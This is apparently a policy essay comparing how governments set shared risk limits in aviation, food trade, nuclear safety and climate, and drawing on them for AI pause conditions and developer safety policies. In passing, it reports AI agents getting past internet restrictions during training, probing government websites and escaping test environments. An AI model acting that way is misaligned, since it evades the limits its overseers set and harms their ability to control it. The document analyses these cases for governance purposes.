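Governments with different attitudes to risk had to deal with shared dangers long before AI. In aviation, they agreed on a numerical limit. In food trade, they agreed on how each country could set its own limit, and in nuclear power, on a procedure for reviewing one another's safety. In climate policy, they agreed on a numerical limit but not on what each country would do to meet it.

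### One number for aircraft separation

Altimeters that work by air pressure become less accurate as an aircraft climbs. From 1960, aircraft above about 29,000 feet therefore had to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically instead of 1,000, unless a region agreed otherwise. After the fuel shortages of the 1970s, airlines had strong reasons to want the 1,000-foot gap back, because it would save fuel and make room for more flights. In 1980 a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, urged states to study whether a return to it would be safe.

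According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four western European countries carried out studies that the panel considered in December 1988. For each study, the countries had to estimate the actual risk of collision and decide on the highest tolerable risk, which aviation calls the target level of safety. The targets ranged from one fatal accident in 100 million flight hours to one in a billion. The panel chose a figure between these, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in 400 million.

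Most of the work behind these targets started from worldwide accident records. Analysts projected the accident rate forward to about the year 2000, so that the target would require an improvement, and then divided the total among causes. Suppose, for illustration, that the projected rate was one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours. If collisions could account for a tenth of these accidents, and errors in keeping height for a quarter of the collisions, the target for height-keeping errors would be 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. Some analysts also calculated how many years would pass between collisions at a given target, and adjusted the target until the interval seemed acceptable.

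Starting from past accidents probably made agreement easier. States had to say only how much safer flying should become, not how much danger they would accept overall. A government that wanted a very loose target would have had to defend letting flying become more dangerous than it already was.

The 1988 target covered only errors in the aircraft's own height-keeping. In 1997 the North Atlantic became the first region to bring in the 1,000-foot gap, and its planners added an overall target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ that included mistakes by pilots and air traffic controllers. These estimates for 2025 come from ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026):

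| Fatal accidents per billion flight hours | Target | Pacific area | Asia area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height-keeping errors | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Operational risk, including human error | – | 5.45 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 5 | 5.67 | 1.55 |

The Pacific area missed the overall target by about 13%, although its aircraft kept height more than ten times as well as required. Collisions are too rare for anyone to have found this out by counting them. The area has about 3.8 million flight hours a year, and ICAO counts one collision as two accidents, so there would be a collision about every 104 years if the area met the target exactly, and about every 92 years at the estimated risk. *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?* (Brooker, 2007) describes the same difficulty in Europe, where air traffic control is so safe that the underlying collision rate is very hard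 to estimate. According to the *ASTER Consolidated Final Report* (2010), anyone who derives a target from past accidents also has to allow for large random swings in small numbers of events.

Monitoring agencies therefore collect reports of aircraft that stray 300 feet or more from their assigned height, and use a mathematical model to estimate the collision risk. The Pacific area had 147 such reports in 2025. Human errors in handing aircraft from one control centre to another accounted for 70 of them. This method depends on honest reporting, since an area will look safe if people there hide their mistakes.

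When an agency finds a problem, it tells the state concerned. Under ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2026), that state remains responsible for fixing it. This can work without a penalty. At the boundary between the Mumbai and Muscat control areas, reports fell from 138 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, and the estimated risk fell from 2.79 to 0.04 per billion flight hours. Satellite tracking had improved coverage on the Indian side. The states that review these figures include serious rivals such as China, India, Pakistan and the United States, which all attended the ICAO meeting in Bangkok in the summer of 2026.

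The target has also exposed unsafe plans. *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (Moek and Smeltink, 2007) was needed because the first assessment showed that the narrower gap would not meet the overall target without major improvements to the airspace.

But once everyone has accepted a number, it is hard to renegotiate. Brooker (2016), in *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets*, complains that many aviation targets are decades old and take no account of how much safer flying has become. The height-keeping target, for example, has not changed since 1988.

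### The right to be stricter about food

Countries have less need for a common limit on food, because one country can refuse beef that another eats. The danger for trade is that a government may claim to be cautious about health when it really wants to protect its farmers.

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which dates from 1994, lets each member of the World Trade Organization choose its own "appropriate level of protection". A note to the definition adds that many members call this the "acceptable level of risk", so the treaty leaves the risk threshold to each country. A country that follows international standards gets the benefit of a presumption that its rules are lawful. It may be stricter, but it then has to meet several conditions:

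- It must base its rules on an assessment of the risk.
- It must not make arbitrary distinctions between the levels of protection it chooses in different situations, if these lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- It must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires.
- If the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally, but it must seek better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

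These conditions separate belief from risk attitude, much as the three questions for a company's board do. An importer may refuse a risk that others accept, but it has to show evidence that the risk exists. The consistency condition also lets others criticise a country's choices without telling it how cautious to be.

The best-known test of common food standards was a dispute over beef. The European Community had banned six growth hormones in cattle, and from 1989 it also refused meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada, whose farmers used the hormones, challenged the ban in 1996. The scientific standards that were supposed to bring countries together had only narrowly passed. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, approved standards for five of the hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

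In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Europe could choose a stricter level of protection than the Codex. Europe did not have to put a number on the risk and could rely on a respected minority of scientists. But its ban on hormone-treated beef broke the WTO agreement because its studies did not properly assess the risk from hormone residues in meat. One scientist had estimated that perhaps one in a million women would get breast cancer from eating treated beef. The Appellate Body considered this insufficient because he had not based it on his own studies of such residues.

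Europe kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate with tariffs worth about $117 million a year, and Canada with tariffs worth about C$11 million. The dispute continued through new European studies and more litigation. In 2009 Europe and the United States agreed on a compromise in which Europe kept the ban but let in more hormone-free beef on better terms, and the United States wound down its tariffs.

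Under the agreement, Europe never had to accept the risk that the Americans accepted, though it paid for years to avoid it. The consistency condition had less effect than it might have. Europe allowed pig farmers to use carbadox, a growth promoter that can cause cancer in animals, and the Appellate Body saw no justification for treating it so differently from the hormones. It still found no breach, because nobody had shown that the difference amounted to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Later that year it did find a breach by Australia, which banned fresh salmon but admitted bait and ornamental fish that posed at least as much risk of disease.

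The agreement gives countries less room to act on a dislike of unknown odds. The Appellate Body held that Europe's argument for caution while the science was unsettled did not excuse it from assessing the risk. A country that wants to wait can use the provisional rule, but it must keep looking for evidence. For AI, where most of the evidence is still missing, a similar rule would let a government act early but require it to keep investigating.

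### Peer review for nuclear safety

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments wanted common rules for nuclear power stations but not an international inspector who could close them. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires each party to have a regulator separate from the promoters of nuclear power, to assess the safety of its plants, and to report on what it has done. The convention sets no maximum probability of an accident. The parties meet at least every three years to question one another about their reports. These discussions are confidential, and the convention imposes no fines for inadequate answers.

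Under the convention, a state that can't upgrade an unsafe plant should shut it down as soon as practically possible. But the state may consider its energy needs and the economic and social effects when deciding on the timing, so two states could apply the rule to similar plants and close them years apart.

Japan had taken part in four rounds of review before a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but the reviews had not led it to protect the plant against a wave of that size. Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would have turned a general aim into a binding duty. States would have had to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to prevent releases that would contaminate the surroundings for years, and to upgrade existing plants towards the same objective.

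The parties met in Vienna in February 2015 but could not reach consensus on the amendment, which the United States and others opposed. They instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has much of the amendment's content but is not legally binding. The declaration applies the Swiss objective to new plants and asks states to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing ones.

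The treatment of existing plants helps explain both the failure and the compromise. A strict rule for future reactors costs a country little until it builds one, but applying it to existing reactors could require expensive rebuilding. Countries with many old plants therefore had much more to lose, whatever their attitudes to risk. Since 2015, states have reported on the declaration at their review meetings, which keeps the subject on the agenda. But severe accidents are so rare that it is hard to know how much danger the reviews have prevented.

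### Britain's three bands

Britain deals with disagreement about acceptable risk by using two limits instead of one. Its safety regulator set out the approach in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. The two nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite, for the risk of death to a member of the public, create three bands:

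| Risk of death per plant-year | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The middle band covers a hundredfold range. Within it, "reasonably practicable" means that an operator may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

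Suppose 1,000 people living near a plant each face a one in 100,000 risk of death a year for 40 years. The expected number of deaths is 0.4. A new filter would halve it, saving 0.2 lives. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter's benefit is £400,000. An inspector who thinks a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at twice the benefit would demand the filter at any price up to £800,000. Another, who sets the limit at ten times the benefit, would demand it at any price up to £4 million. They differ in caution, but they can work under the same rule and argue only about whether the plant needs the filter.

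The same arrangement would suit the two companies with the risk functions √*x* and *x*⁵, which disagree only about projects with a chance of catastrophe between about 0.2% and 2%. If these two figures were the boundaries between the bands, neither company would have to compromise in the outer bands. In the middle band, the bolder company could go ahead, but only after adding every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. To a risk-neutral actor, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 1.5% to 1% is worth half as much as a success, so the company would have to accept a safeguard that cost that much.

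The cautious company could refuse to carry out a 1% project itself, but it would still be exposed to its rival's. The bands only help if someone can estimate a project's risk well enough to tell which band it is in, though they are wide enough that a rough estimate would often do. Because the bands limit the risk to each individual, a regulator worried about very large accidents also needs a frequency-severity limit.

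### A temperature limit without national shares

The UN climate convention of 1992 committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the level at which it becomes dangerous. A political agreement in Copenhagen supplied a limit of 2°C, which governments formally adopted in Cancún, promising to review whether it should be 1.5°C. Small island states wanted the lower limit because rising seas threatened their existence, so their demand is not evidence that they were unusually averse to risk.

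The parties to the Paris Agreement of 2015 aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Because the agreement included both figures, countries that preferred different limits could sign without settling which mattered more. Each country decides how much to cut its emissions, but it has to submit a new pledge every five years that goes further than the last. Countries also review their collective progress. A committee can look into failures to comply but can't punish them.

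The Paris Agreement does not assign each country a share of the emissions cuts, partly in reaction to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which had set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew from it. Dropping assigned shares brought nearly every country into the Paris Agreement, but it left nobody responsible for the gap between the countries' pledges and the temperature limit.

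The UN Environment Programme estimated in November 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out their Paris Agreement pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. Projections were 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. The falling price of solar and wind power contributed to the improvement, and the agreement may have too. Temperatures in 2024 were more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, a first for a calendar year, although the agreement's 1.5°C limit refers to a long-term average. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

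The same arithmetic would apply to a limit on the total risk from AI. Suppose five developers agree that the combined chance of catastrophe should stay below 1%, but don't divide it among themselves. If each takes a 0.5% risk, which looks modest on its own, and the risks are independent, the total is about 2.5%. To meet the limit with equal shares, each would have to keep its risk to about 0.2%. Aviation's analysts divided the total risk before they set their target, which is one reason a state can tell whether its own airspace meets it. Another is that each collision risk belongs to a particular part of the sky. The experiments on uncertain danger points suggest that climate limits also have trouble because a country that emits slightly too much has no clear danger point to fear crossing.

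### Which of these conditions AI has

| | Record of harm | What outsiders can measure | Who is exposed | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | Decades of accidents worldwide | Height errors, and from them the collision risk | Everyone who shares the airspace | The wider gap stays in force |
| Food | Good for many hazards, disputed for hormones | Residues and disease | Mostly the country that eats the food | Each country sets its own rules |
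| Nuclear power | Few severe accidents, but long records of equipment failure | Plant design and operation, and roughly the risk | The operating country and its neighbours | Each country sets its own rules |
| Climate | Long temperature records | Emissions and temperature | Everyone, but very unequally | Emissions continue |
| Frontier AI | No global catastrophe, and a short record of lesser incidents | Many capabilities, but hardly the risk | Potentially everyone | Developers continue to race |

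The most serious gap for AI is the lack of a record of harm, so developers can't take the catastrophe rate of the last thirty years and promise to halve it. Nuclear engineers also had little experience of severe accidents, but they found a partial substitute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results. This method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for frontier AI, because the systems are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments.

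They also describe attempts to adapt the method, one of which traces the paths from an AI system's characteristics to harm and gives the risk as a band, with its assumptions written down. Such estimates would fit a rule like Britain's better than they would fit a single target, though they would still rely heavily on judgement.

Near misses could supply some of the missing record. Developers could tell a common body whenever an AI agent gets out of its test environment without doing damage, which is a little like an aircraft drifting 300 feet from its assigned height. But aviation's monitors have a tested model that turns minutes at the wrong height into a probability of collision, because they know how aircraft move and how many are nearby. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. If everyone reported honestly, a count of escapes would show whether things were getting better or worse, but not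 how close a catastrophe was.

The same few companies and governments will meet again with each new generation of AI systems, so they can punish cheating or return a concession, as Europe and the United States eventually did over beef. This gives less protection if one developer thinks the next generation will put it permanently ahead. Aviation doesn't have this problem, because a state can't gain a permanent lead by cheating on aircraft separation.

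Shared exposure gives AI developers a strong reason to agree, but it also makes the food model less suitable. A country that distrusts hormone-treated beef can ban imports even if its neighbour allows them, but it can't keep out an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control. The right to set stricter rules at home therefore protects a country less with AI, and the parties need minimum standards that apply to everyone. The food agreement mostly limits strict rules instead, by making governments justify them.

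The cases differ most in what happens during negotiations. In aviation, the wider gap between aircraft stayed in force until the states agreed that the narrower one was safe. Airlines that wanted to save fuel had to satisfy the most cautious governments, and delay cost money without adding danger. In AI, delay favours the bolder side because development continues in the meantime. Governments could reverse this by forbidding developers to go beyond a certain point until they had shown that going further was safe. The bolder developers would then be the ones with a reason to speed up the negotiations.

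## Writing a pause condition that different actors can accept

A pause condition is a rule, such as a law, that stops developers at a certain point until they have shown that going further is safe. Anyone drafting one has to settle what triggers the pause, what must stop, what lets work resume, who decides, which exceptions apply and how outsiders check compliance. Cautious and bold actors want different answers to most of these questions, but some wordings suit both.

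Most leading developers already have a rule of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Six companies have both, and only Cohere has neither.

These counts include promises of very different strength. If Microsoft couldn't sufficiently reduce a risk, it would pause development and deployment until safeguards were adequate. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Google DeepMind may continue with a dangerous model if, for example, its safeguards have brought the risk to an "appropriate level", and the company decides what level is appropriate.

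### The trigger

A developer that thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away can promise to pause if they appear, because it expects to lose little by promising. Suppose a pause would lose it half the value of a success, and it puts the chance of having to pause at 2%. Its expected loss from the promise is then 1% of the value of a success. A more worried developer might put the chance at 60% and make the same promise because it expects the pause to prevent a disaster. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends promises of this form partly because companies can adopt them without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent.

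The weakness is that the first developer signed because of a forecast, so its promise becomes less reliable as the trigger gets closer.

The evidence may also be too unclear to show whether a pause condition has been met. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its review of two and a half years with its own thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

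The wording therefore has to settle who bears the burden of proof. If testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, a bold developer will want to continue until the crossing is proven, while a cautious one will want to stop until it is ruled out. A compromise is to require the safeguards as soon as there is serious doubt, and a halt only if the developer can't provide them. Anthropic did the first part of this when it applied safeguards without being sure that its models needed them. It could also be unclear whether a model has crossed a perplexity limit, since scores depend on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

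### What stops, and what starts it again

Developers who accept more risk lose less by halting release than by halting training, since they can keep improving a model they aren't selling. Halting release alone won't satisfy cautious actors, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company can use one to build its successor. According to METR, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, would restrict a model's release if it couldn't prevent misuse, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it couldn't secure the model. Because each measure responds to a specific missing safeguard, both sides can see its purpose, which makes it easier to accept than a general halt. The rule would not cover dangers from the company's own use of the model.

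Differences in risk attitude matter most in deciding when to resume. Suppose a project starts with a 1.5% chance of catastrophe, and safety work halves that chance every three months. With *k* = 99, and ignoring the cost of delay, an actor with the risk function √*x* wouldn't pause at all. A risk-neutral actor would resume after less than two months, and an actor with the risk function *x*⁵ would resume after nearly nine. If they agreed on a fixed date between these, the pause would end then even if the safety work had failed. If the condition set no date, bold developers might fear that a regulator would keep finding reasons to wait.

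The parties could instead agree on a test and bargain over how demanding to make it. If outside testers try 300 times to defeat a safeguard and never succeed, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. To be as confident that it fails less than 0.2% of the time, they would need about 1,500 attempts without a success. Meeting the cautious party's stricter demand would then mostly mean paying for more testing, and that party could offer to share the cost. But the attempts have to resemble what real attackers or misbehaving models would do, and the failure rate of one safeguard isn't the probability of a catastrophe.

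### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes the final decision to release a model and may accept whatever risk remains. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to leaving such decisions to companies alone, because everyone bears the risk. The earlier argument about a developer's claim to use its own attitude to risk leads to the same conclusion.

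An outside panel still needs a voting rule, and cautious and bold actors will want different ones. Suppose there are five evaluators. Each has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model and a 30% chance of missing the danger in an unsafe one. If their errors are independent:

| Objections needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a safe model | Chance of passing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.2% |
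| Two | 8% | 3% |
| Three | 0.9% | 16% |

A cautious actor will prefer the first rule and a bold actor will prefer the third, but both might accept the second because it avoids most of the errors each fears.

Giving the decision to a government also raises the question of what happens while the two sides argue. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court first.

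Critics said this would make dangerous models harder to stop than under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties had introduced in July. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft, but the wording it called imprecise was about which state laws the bill would override. Under a procedure like the one in the draft, the model could stay in use while the court considered the case. An alternative would let an agency stop a model at once for, say, 30 days, and require a court's approval for anything longer. This would give cautious actors a halt during the hearing, while assuring those more willing to take risks of a time limit and court review.

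### Exceptions for what rivals do

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company restated a promise it had first made in 2023. It would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect that February and made the promise to delay depend on competitors:

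| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in building a model that could greatly accelerate research | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has one better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
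| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No delay |

The policy lists only the first three situations and omits the one in the last row. That is also the situation in which teams in the race model have the most reason to cut safety.

Anthropic's main reason for not pausing alone is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could achieve alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

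A company could accept these reasons without becoming more willing to take risks. Suppose rivals create a 3% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic would add 0.5 percentage points by continuing, but its safety research would make the rivals' systems safer. If the research lowers the rivals' risk by 0.7 points, continuing reduces the total to 2.8%. If it lowers their risk by only 0.3 points, continuing raises the total to 3.2%. Nobody has measured this effect, and the company that estimates it also profits from continuing. Version 3.0 offers some protection, because Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve any decision in which such comparisons play a major role.

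Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update so far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", although he thought it better to say so openly than to break them quietly later. A commenter on the *LessWrong* post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as a binding commitment. If the commenter is right, other people relied on that promise and will trust Anthropic's next one less.

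The old promise had an exception, however. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its survey of members' frameworks that Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would still have had to stay more conservative than that competitor and call for government action.

OpenAI has a similar provision, which lets it relax its requirements if another company has verifiably released a system with similar capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. Two companies with this clause couldn't weaken each other's safeguards step by step, since neither could fall below the other. But a careless third company with a capable model could give both of them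 grounds to relax their requirements.

Google DeepMind thinks its measures work only if others match them. The Frontier Model Forum quotes the company's warning that its adoption of these measures "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. The warning is honest about the incentives, but it doesn't specify how much adoption by others would be enough, and if every company set the same condition, none would have to begin.

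### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

OpenAI's provision is a marginal-risk clause, meaning that a system is assessed by the risk it adds to a baseline. Here the baseline includes what rivals have already released. This is a problem because each release can become part of the next baseline.

Suppose the absolute chance of catastrophe is 1%, and a release passes if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the latest baseline. If each release adds the full 0.2 points, the chance reaches 3% after ten releases, even though every one passed. If the baseline had stayed at 1%, the second release would have failed, because it would have brought the total increase to 0.4 points. The Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

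The drift is especially hard to notice for someone who weights probabilities with Prelec's curve. With α at 0.65, going from no risk to 0.2% raises the weight by about 3.8 percentage points, while going from 2.8% to 3% raises it by only about 0.3. An actor that would have been very strict when there was no existing risk may therefore approve the later releases.

There is still a good case for marginal clauses. If anyone can already download a model that gives certain dangerous instructions, withholding another that gives the same ones prevents little harm. A developer that keeps to a fixed standard may lose customers to a less careful one, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that companies could sustain such a standard without common rules. A fixed baseline also does not account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

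Companies mix the two approaches. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so later releases can't raise that baseline. Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download.

A shared rule could limit both the risk each release adds and the total risk. In the example, limits of 0.2 percentage points per release and 1.5% in total would allow two releases and block the third. Bold developers could release models that add little risk, and cautious ones would know the maximum total risk. But companies would race to use up the remaining allowance before their rivals did, so the parties would have to divide it in advance. They would also have to estimate differences of 0.2 percentage points, which nobody can yet do for AI.

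### Limits that wait for enough signatures

Some treaties take effect only once enough parties have joined, which lets a country sign without the risk of being bound alone. To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. Anthropic has suggested a looser condition for AI. Scientific American reports that the company thinks a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

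The four-lab example shows how the required number changes each lab's incentives. Each lab runs a 4% risk unless it joins a limit of 1%, which halves the benefit of success. For a risk-neutral lab that counts only a tenth of the harm:

| Labs under the limit | Value to a lab inside | Value to a lab outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.64 |
| 1 | −0.79 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.21 | +0.25 |
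| 4 | +0.09 | – |

No lab would adopt the limit alone, because its payoff would fall from −0.64 to −0.79. If the limit takes effect once two labs have signed, two have a reason to sign, but the others do better by staying out. If it takes effect only when all four have signed, all four have a reason to sign, because any lab that refused would bring back the race and get −0.64 instead of +0.09.

A unanimity requirement also gives every lab a veto, including one that cares more about beating its rivals than about safety. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Some never did, and nearly thirty years later it still wasn't in force. AI development would continue while a pause agreement waited for signatures. The drafters could require only the labs near the frontier to sign, and set a date after which the agreement would take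 effect among a smaller group.

### Evaluators inside the company

A lab that accepts a limit because other labs have accepted it needs to know whether those labs are keeping to it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic planned to give the evaluators desks, entry badges and company laptops. OpenAI made a similar commitment, and the White House Accord encouraged the idea.

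Embedded evaluators can see things that test scores don't show. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and that the next month METR found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Applying a rule about AI speeding up AI research requires figures like this.

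Bold companies worry about losing trade secrets, but they may accept evaluators who see almost everything and publish only whether the company is complying. So far, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them full employee-like access, largely to protect intellectual property. The evaluators' independence matters too. Anthropic's draft bill would have let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

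### Amodei's proposals and the pauses of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. According to Common Dreams (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally. The government could block a model it found unsafe, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The federal law would be a minimum standard, because Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits.

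The speed limit is the most specific proposal. It would bar a new frontier model from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. Adding 60 to 90 days to the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would make that cycle 45 to 67% longer. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make it three to four times as long. These are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. A developer that doubts AI will speed up research much can expect relatively little delay from the rule, while one that fears a runaway process gets a rule that slows progress proportionally more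 as it accelerates.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would lengthen a 134-day cycle by about a tenth at most. It exempts safety work, so a company in a hurry might be tempted to describe other research that way. The wait was one of several pauses that companies imposed on themselves in the autumn:

| | Trigger | What stopped | What lets it resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions during training | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
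| Anthropic, next model | No incident | Pretraining, the first stage of training, from November until at least January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security |
| Anthropic, new releases | Concern about detecting misuse | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |
| Anthropic, research use | A new model advances the frontier | Using it in research to improve later models' capabilities | 14 days |

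The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent getting around internet restrictions, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August.

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks shows that a company can stop before anything goes wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved staff to security work during the delay and, by its own count, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

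The company that paused decides when to resume, except in the 14-day wait, which ends automatically. These pauses also didn't bind anyone else. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

### Objections from both sides

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down isn't enough. In September they introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Supporting a ban doesn't require an extreme attitude to risk, because at the concerned experts' estimate even a risk-neutral actor with *k* = 99 would refuse.

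Other critics doubt that the proposed conditions would stop the right things. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models case by case would give companies a "stamp of approval" for continuing dangerously. This is a serious objection to any condition that relies on testing. Keeping companies liable for the harm they cause would make approval less valuable to them but wouldn't improve the tests.

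Bullock liked many of the proposals but distrusted Anthropic, the company behind them. As Common Dreams reports, he pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported wasn't designed to do what Amodei's essay describes.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. In his view, Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never how to ensure that the officials with the power to shut it down are trustworthy too. He also thinks that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let today's leaders write the rules and keep competitors out. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not one that was about to catch up with the leaders.

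Le Pogam thinks officials would have too much power, while Westover and Sheffield expect them to approve too much. Conditions that leave officials little discretion would reduce both concerns. Officials need very little judgment to enforce a 60-day wait but a great deal to decide whether to extend it, so a law could require them to publish their reasons and get a court's approval for each extension.

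## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

None of the main laws and agreements on frontier AI in place by early December 2026 set a common limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Most require each company to choose and publish its own limits, or to let someone inspect its safety work.

| | Parties | What they have to do | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
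| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | Publish thresholds, and stop if safeguards can't keep risks below them | Each company | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop shared thresholds | Left for later | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | Define and justify an acceptable level for each large-scale risk | Each company, answering to the EU's AI Office | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law |
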